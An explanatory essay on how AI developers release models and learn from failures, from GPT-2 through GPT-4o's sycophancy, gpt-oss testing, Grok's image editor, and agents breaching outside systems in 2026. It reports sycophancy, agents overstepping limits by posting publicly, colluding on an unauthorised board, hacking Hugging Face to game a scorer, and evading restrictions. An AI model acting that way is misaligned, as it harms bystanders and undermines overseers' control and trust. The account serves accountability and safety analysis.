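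Reason Foundation defends the permissive American approach, under which testing was legal in nearly every state before legislators had considered it. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, wanted detailed national safety rules before any more prototypes went on public roads. Reason replies that testing should come before the rules. Federal agencies generally base technical rules on standards written by private bodies, which had not finished writing them, and many of the standards would need data from road tests. Reason also argues that delay would lead to more deaths if self-driving cars turn out to be safer than human drivers.

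This is a good argument against demanding a complete performance standard before testing begins, but a much weaker one against the requirements the NTSB proposed after Herzberg's death. Under those, companies would submit a safety plan, including how they would keep operators attentive, and experts would review it before testing started. A reviewer would not have needed road data to ask Uber why it had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, or who was checking that its operators watched the road.

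## Language models released to the public, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

It is harder to predict how a language model will fail than how a self-driving car will, because a car has one job and a crash is easy to recognise. People bring tax questions, homework and thoughts of suicide to the same language model, and its maker may learn of a use only after millions of people have adopted it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, treats this as a reason to release its models and learn from what happens. It has changed what it means by this several times since 2019.

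### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before its text stopped making sense. It withheld the full version because it feared misuse, but let selected news outlets try a demonstration. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It could not withdraw a published version, because anyone could copy it, but it could still decide not to publish the next one.

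Misuse did not surge, even after the full release. This suggests that the danger was small rather than averted by the nine-month delay, although nobody knew that in February.

OpenAI kept more control over its next models. From June 2020, it ran them on its own computers and let developers send requests through an interface, so it could watch for abuse and cut people off. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most, and that it would not have learned this from research alone. The finding is good evidence for learning from release, since a developer that guesses wrongly about misuse will also test for the wrong things.

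ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI called it a research preview, but anyone could sign up, and by April 2025 it had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, as progressively larger versions. With ChatGPT, it released successive models, and each new one could reach nearly all users at once. In practice, this is how staged release differs from iterative deployment, though a developer can combine them.

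### The dispute over the 2025 policy

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long held that a company has to ship products and learn from them. In a January 2025 blog post, "Reflections", he wrote that the best way to make an AI system safe was to release it gradually and repeatedly, partly because this gave society time to adapt. Two months later, OpenAI explained its reasons at more length in *How we think about safety and alignment*.

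The argument depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. If it does, today's weak systems are useful mainly as practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gave this as its reason for withholding GPT-2. It had since come to expect a series of steadily more useful systems, in which case the way to make the next one safe is "to learn from the current system".

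Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped to plan the GPT-2 release, objected that this account was historically wrong. He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because the company had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden jumps. He worried that OpenAI might use the story to make the caution of 2019 look foolish. People who raised concerns later would then need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping".

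Brundage has the better case on GPT-2, since OpenAI did release it in steps. His fear about the burden of proof also has precedents in the Kehoe rule for leaded petrol and the FAA's wait for data after the second 737 MAX crash. But OpenAI did not adopt such a rule in its statement. It recommended acting before risks fully materialise, and said that future models might be released only to trusted users or in constrained settings. The written policy does not rule out the tendency Brundage objected to, and whether the company would give in to it depended on decisions it had yet to make.

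Other critics questioned the premise of iterative deployment. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the approach works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would stay that way. OpenAI called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, described the approach as "reckless experimenting on the public".

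The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that iterative deployment is currently helpful on balance, but only if developers also use it to find out when to stop. He thinks that several past models were abrupt changes, and that at a later one, existing safety methods may fail just as the system becomes capable enough for the failure to matter. In its statement, OpenAI does not specify a finding that would lead it to stop releasing models, though its separate Preparedness Framework sets limits for some dangers.

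Mowshowitz also points out that ChatGPT's largest effects, a rush of spending on language models and OpenAI's shift to being a product company, had little to do with what its users typed. User feedback could not have revealed these effects, and taking ChatGPT offline would not have reversed them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Seven weeks after the statement, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update should have suited the company's method well, because the change was small, the model ran on OpenAI's own computers, and staff were monitoring it. OpenAI had already changed the model's personality and helpfulness several times. After this update, the model became sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of truth or their interests. It encouraged impulsive acts and reinforced anger and doubts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one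 user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and received them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the cause. In the last part of training, the model writes answers, an automatic system scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's guidelines. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations.

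Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably increased sycophancy further, because people tend to reward agreement. OpenAI presented this explanation as an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without each change in turn to confirm it.

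OpenAI then ran its usual checks. Offline tests, which score a model on prepared questions before release, generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with other people's. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talked to the model and judged its manner, said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

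OpenAI decided that the experts' unease was too subjective to outweigh the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed, because its measures included thumbs-up clicks, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. A model that flatters people will do well in both training and the A/B test. The offline tests did not depend on users' approval, but they did not measure sycophancy, so the experts' unease was the main warning in the review.

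The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, complaints and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, compared with two years for Boeing's repair of MCAS.

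OpenAI rightly cites the episode as evidence that real use exposes problems its tests miss, but it did not need to give the update to every user to find this one. The company completed the rollout and then monitored it for two days. If it had stopped at 1% of users, about five million people a week would still have been using the new version, probably enough to produce the same complaints. OpenAI also had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to suspect that a change in training had made the chatbot suddenly enthusiastic about their plans.

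### What the withdrawal repaired

Restoring the old version ended the exposure for all users, even those who had never heard of the problem. But it could not undo a resignation, a quarrel or a decision to stop taking medication that the model had encouraged. OpenAI's account contains no estimate of how many people acted on such advice, and the company would have struggled to produce one because it sees conversations but seldom what users do afterwards.

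OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat behaviour such as sycophancy and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement. It planned an optional early phase for volunteers, who would know they were taking part in a test. It admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

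The version of GPT-4o that the rollback restored is also the subject of serious accusations. Most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health concern GPT-4o in general, and some of the events at issue happened before the April update.

### Small percentages of 800 million people

Six months after the rollback, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provided the company's first figures on users in distress. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap.

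Altman had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The table converts the rates into numbers of people for 800 million users and, assuming the rates stayed the same, for 1.2 billion.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

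If the number of users grows from 800 million to 1.2 billion, the weekly figure in the second row rises by 600,000 people, even if the chatbot is no more dangerous. The weekly figures can't be summed to get an annual total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

Conversations of this kind are hard to count. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a rare disease, where even a good test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 500 out of every million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 90% of them would find 450. If it also wrongly flagged one in every 4,000 of the other users, it would add about 250 false alarms, for a total of about 700, or 0.07%. This hypothetical detector would produce the rate that OpenAI reported, but more than a third of the users it flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI did not publish the error rates needed to check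 how realistic this example is.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's distress. In any large population, some people are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some of them will use ChatGPT. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, which would raise the rate among users even if talking to it helped them. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* wrongly described the 560,000 as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help. The estimate is based on signs of distress in conversations, not on requests for help.

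As with Vioxx, researchers need a comparison group to find out whether the chatbot makes things worse. OpenAI could create one more easily than a drug company could, because it already gives different versions of its models to different users, but the test would have to be large. Suppose a new version raised the share of users with signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.18%. Among 800 million users, that would be 240,000 more people every week. An A/B test with 10,000 users on each version would find about 15 cases on the old version and 18 on the new. A gap that small often arises by chance, so the test could look reassuring and miss the harm. With a million users on each version, there would be about 1,500 and 1,800 cases, a gap that would almost never arise by chance.

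OpenAI published the estimates along with an improved model. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians, and reported that in ordinary use its latest version of GPT-5 gave 65% fewer answers that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but an improvement seems likely. OpenAI measured only the chatbot's answers, so the figures don't show whether fewer people came to harm.

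### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August, in the first case of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and isolated him from his family.

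They rely partly on strict product liability, under which a maker can be responsible for a defective product even if it was not careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the claim is that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that the chatbot had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also said that he had told the chatbot that people around him ignored him when he reached out to them, and it blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms forbid users to seek advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very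 way it was programmed to act" (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

The earlier suicidal thoughts are directly relevant to causation but do not settle it, because a product can make an existing danger worse. The 100 referrals show that a safeguard was working, but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. The argument from the terms of use is the weakest, at least on safety, because OpenAI knew that people in crisis would use ChatGPT regardless of the terms. Outsiders cannot weigh the evidence properly while the chat logs remain sealed.

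The case is unresolved. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, joined it with other California cases so that one court could handle their shared questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that they were on hold until a trial judge took over. In a separate suit over a murder-suicide, a federal judge refused to pause proceedings while a similar state case continues, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

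Many more suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026 alone. State attorneys general brought eight of them, mainly alleging that OpenAI had falsely advertised ChatGPT as safe. Florida had already sued in June. The states treat the models' sycophancy as a way of keeping people hooked. If they can prove that, they would undercut OpenAI's account that the sycophancy of April 2025 was an accident of training. A false advertising claim may also be easier to win than Raine, since a state can argue that the company misled customers without showing what caused a particular death.

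In another group of cases, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI makes the broader argument that ChatGPT is not a product at all, "much less a defective one", in the words of Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In late November, it again asked the court to dismiss these claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. If courts accept this argument, they will remove one of the remedies on which Adam Thierer's permissionless innovation relies. Families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company had been careless, mostly with evidence that the company holds.

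### The return to restricted access

By 2026, the most capable models were skilled at breaking into computer systems, a danger that developers were less willing to study by releasing the models. In April, Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations for defensive security work and did not offer it to the public.

OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest on its own scale. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have the full capabilities. Paying ChatGPT users would get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards over time. This is close to the method OpenAI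 used for GPT-2, except that it can still switch Astra off.

A developer can still learn from a restricted release. Security specialists can find out whether a model helps them repair flaws, which of its findings are false, and how it behaves during long tasks on real software. The developer knows who these specialists are and can ask them what happened. Small releases also expose faults that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, describes how the company paused a model after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure.

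But developers choose trusted users because they are unlikely to abuse the model. If 300 of them use it for months and none uses it to attack anyone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the rate of misuse among people like them, but no bound for criminals. Specialists at work are also unlikely to confide in the model at night or come to depend on it, so restricted access would not have revealed the problems with GPT-4o. A small group will probably also not think of unexpected kinds of misuse like those OpenAI discovered after it opened its interface to developers in 2020.

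Astra's public release fills only some of these gaps. Millions of people will test whether the safeguards hold, including a few who will try hard to break them, while approved testers use the full capabilities. Neither group shows what would happen if hostile users had the full capabilities, which is what the restrictions exist to prevent. OpenAI has good reason not to find out by trying it, because even if it withdrew the model within a day, it could not recover data that an attacker had already stolen with it. To decide whether to loosen the safeguards, OpenAI therefore needs evidence from people it pays to attack them and from simulations of what a successful attacker could do.

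## Open weights and generated images that cannot be recalled

OpenAI can switch off GPT-6 Astra because the model runs on computers the company controls. A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights and sends users only the answers, so it can replace the model for everyone within a day or so, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to copy. If it later finds a fault, it can release a better version and delete the old one from its website, but it cannot change or delete the copies on other people's machines.

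Most safeguards work only while the developer hosts the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to detect misuse, control who has access, improve safeguards as people find ways around them, and withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after publication, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

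### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem when it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but those refusals were poor evidence of what a determined person could do with a copy. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore modelled an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They made a version that almost never refused, with little loss of ability. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber security, and compared them with models that people could already use.

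OpenAI tested whether any version reached "High" on its scale of danger. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its hosted model o3 below that level. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

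After the cyber training, scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of these puzzles would take 367 attempts at each, which is practical for someone working offline but would probably attract attention on a live system. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

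The biology version of gpt-oss generally scored higher than other open models, but OpenAI had not given those models the same training, so the tests understated what an attacker could get from them. On most tests, an existing open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available to everyone.

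OpenAI explains that it placed more emphasis than in earlier releases on the additional harm gpt-oss might cause, because it could do so little after publishing the model. A company that hosts a model can leave some questions to monitoring and correct its mistakes later. OpenAI had to answer those questions before it released gpt-oss, and it had to test versions that it never intended to release. This process is closer to the approval of a medicine than to a ChatGPT update, except that OpenAI both designed the tests and judged the results.

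Testing before release cannot fully replace monitoring, because misuse often takes forms that testers did not expect, as OpenAI found with its earlier models. A model can also become more useful to an attacker after release without any change to its weights, as people build better software around it. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and acknowledged that better ones might have raised the scores, so the limit they measured in 2025 may not hold for as long as copies of the model exist.

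Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is one safeguard that might still work after a model is copied. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, but the model did as well at biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without the cut.

### Many small additions

There is a good argument for judging a release by the risk it adds. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one deprives everyone else of it without protecting anyone. But each release raises the baseline that developers use to judge the next one.

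Data from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one score for general ability, show how small advances can add up. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 that December. Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 in January 2026 and 151.6 in April. No step exceeded 3.4 points, but together they added almost six, taking open models from below the score of OpenAI's o3 to above that of its later GPT-5. The uncertainty range around each score spans at least nine points, so each developer could honestly have reported no clear advance on the previous model. These scores do not measure danger, but dangerous abilities could build up in the same way.

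Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk. A fixed limit such as High stays the same when a competitor publishes a model, but it works only if every leading developer respects it. Once one of them publishes a model above the limit, the others lose sales by staying below it and protect hardly anyone.

### What openness offers

Open weights cannot be recalled, but this permanence is useful to people who build on a model, because its maker cannot change or discontinue it. AISI also points out that they can adapt the model to their needs and run it without sending data to the provider. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights, which also lets outsiders check a developer's claims.

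Openness also limits the power of a few companies. The owner of a hosted model decides who may use it, for what purpose and at what price, and can change those terms. This control matters more as businesses and governments come to depend on these models.

Defenders also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article finds this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

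### How far open models trail

Open models would be much less worrying if defenders always had better ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models released since January trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

The lag seems longer in cyber security. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, puts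 Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

A model's standing on one hacking test may not hold on another. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at finding known flaws in software but trailed them at exploiting flaws. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes tests by the company Vals in which an open DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. In the harder break-in, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27.

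*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that it was already too late to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people. That was probably premature. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models when it appeared in August, it matched those from early 2026, before Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview in April. AISI counts Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and does not claim to know how soon open models will match it.

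### What the lag gives defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who have the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers can download something equally good. For example, CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

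A repair protects only people who have installed it, so the lag is long enough only if defenders can find a flaw, fix it and get the fix onto users' machines before the lag ends. If finding and fixing a flaw takes two months and installation takes another seven, a six-month lag leaves some users exposed for three months.

Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 was already good enough for this, so its distance behind the best closed model no longer mattered. Users' safety depended on how quickly Mozilla could deliver the fix after publishing it.

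Z.ai tried to give defenders a head start with GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Two weeks may be enough to find a reason to cancel a release, but it may be too short for defenders to fix their software, since Mozilla's burst of repairs took about a month.

In October 2026, so many critical software flaws came to light that the month became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but thinks the strain on emergency responders may mean the system is working. The number of disclosed flaws cannot show whether it is, because that number rises when either defenders or attackers search harder.

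A lag of a few months would help much less in biology, because nobody can update defenses against a new pathogen overnight. Vaccines and stockpiles usually take far longer than six months to prepare.

### Grok's image editor

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw the model, but it cannot recall the images the model has already produced. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs with Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. Mathrubhumi reported that users could pick a photograph of a real person and type an instruction such as "remove her clothes", and Grok would post the result on X.

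The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, checked a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated in the 11 days to 9 January. About 65% were sexualised, which implies roughly three million in total, including an estimated 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. CCDH's figure for women was almost two million, according to Newswav, so the two estimates largely agree.

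The figure for children is less certain. It is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. It is also hard to judge the age of a person in a generated image. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Some adults may have altered pictures of themselves, but these are unlikely to make up most of the three million.

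X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on edits that undressed real people on 14 January. It also blocked such edits where they were illegal. The separate Grok app reportedly still made them. Several countries banned Grok.

X took 16 days to impose the technical limits, although Grok was posting the images in public. At the average rate, switching the feature off after two days would have prevented nearly 2.5 million of the three million images. X could not have recalled the rest, because anyone who saw an image could save it and post it elsewhere. Most of the harm fell on bystanders, whose only involvement was having a photograph online.

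xAI had little to learn from this release. Tools for undressing people in photographs had been spreading since 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). A few xAI employees could have tested in an afternoon, with photographs of themselves, whether Grok would produce such images.

### The European ban

The outrage over Grok led the European Union to ban the technology as well as act against the images. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Entrevue, the ban covers both services designed for this purpose and those without sufficient protection against it, so it can apply to a general chatbot such as Grok. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, depending on the case, according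 to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said removing content after the harm was done was not nearly enough. For this one kind of harm, the EU has abandoned correction after release and expects companies to have safeguards before they offer a product.

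Enforcement started badly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the first day. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the Act. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Keeping them off could reduce the number of casual users even where regulators cannot reach the sites themselves.

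The rule will probably work best against large companies that could lose business in Europe. It will be much harder to enforce against someone who runs a published image model at home, because no company can switch that copy off and no regulator can see what it produces.

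## AI agents that reached real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests run by the models' developers. The models were working as agents, which means they used software tools to take actions over many steps instead of only answering questions. Unlike a chatbot that gives its user bad advice, an agent that reaches the internet can put people who have never heard of it at risk, well before its developer releases it.

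### A trial inside OpenAI

On 20 July, OpenAI reported on limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it also misbehaved in ways that the company's evaluations had not caught. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

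OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one, the model tried to enter other employees' computing workspaces without good reason, but failed. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious breach.

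OpenAI concluded that the episode supported iterative deployment, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This is reasonable for faults that stay inside the company. OpenAI limited and monitored access, so it could stop the trial before many people relied on the model.

But one of the faults affected people outside OpenAI. OpenAI had assigned the model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions, though, were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model did so. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already copied the method. Six successive record entries cite it, including one from an Anthropic model that another company was evaluating.

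The copying did no harm, and the contestants gained a useful technique. But closing the post could not undo the technique's spread, and OpenAI would have had the same problem if the model had published something dangerous. A small drug trial largely confines harm to its participants, but an agent restricted to 20 users can affect many more people than those 20.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day it published that report, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The new safeguards could not help because the company had deliberately left them off during the test, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it disclosed its role on 21 July.

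The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI runs such tests partly to decide what safeguards a model will need, and it had switched off the usual ones to measure the models' full ability. The main model was a research prototype it never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%). Agents working on these tasks rarely gave up, and some went looking for answers on other companies' servers.

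OpenAI asked two outside groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), summarising their report, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but between 7 and 13 July they used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, so that they could pass off cheating as a genuine solution. OpenAI found that this could not have raised their scores, because its own version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

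The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to several groups of them. They obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also took control of part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. By late July, OpenAI had counted four affected accounts on four outside services. Its own customers' data was unaffected.

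Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, by which time agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

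Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and gaining internet access they should not have had. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down an internal service. The leaders who handled the outage did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen, so the company repaired the service and resumed the tests.

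OpenAI also had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it did not run them on these tests. It says the version of its monitoring system in place in late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. By then OpenAI knew what to look for, so the July version might have done less well.

### What the investigators could examine

METR and Redwood took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and reasoning. But the investigation was small. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the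 signs in May and the week when agents were loose in OpenAI's own network. The agreement also excluded the extent of the security damage, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's planned remedies.

An air crash investigator would consider these questions the most important, and an aircraft maker cannot choose which days the investigator examines. A commenter on the report's version on LessWrong, an online forum, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like the NTSB's, by law if necessary. METR has since said that a thorough inquiry would need investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without access to the models, investigators can describe what the agents did but cannot test explanations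 of why.

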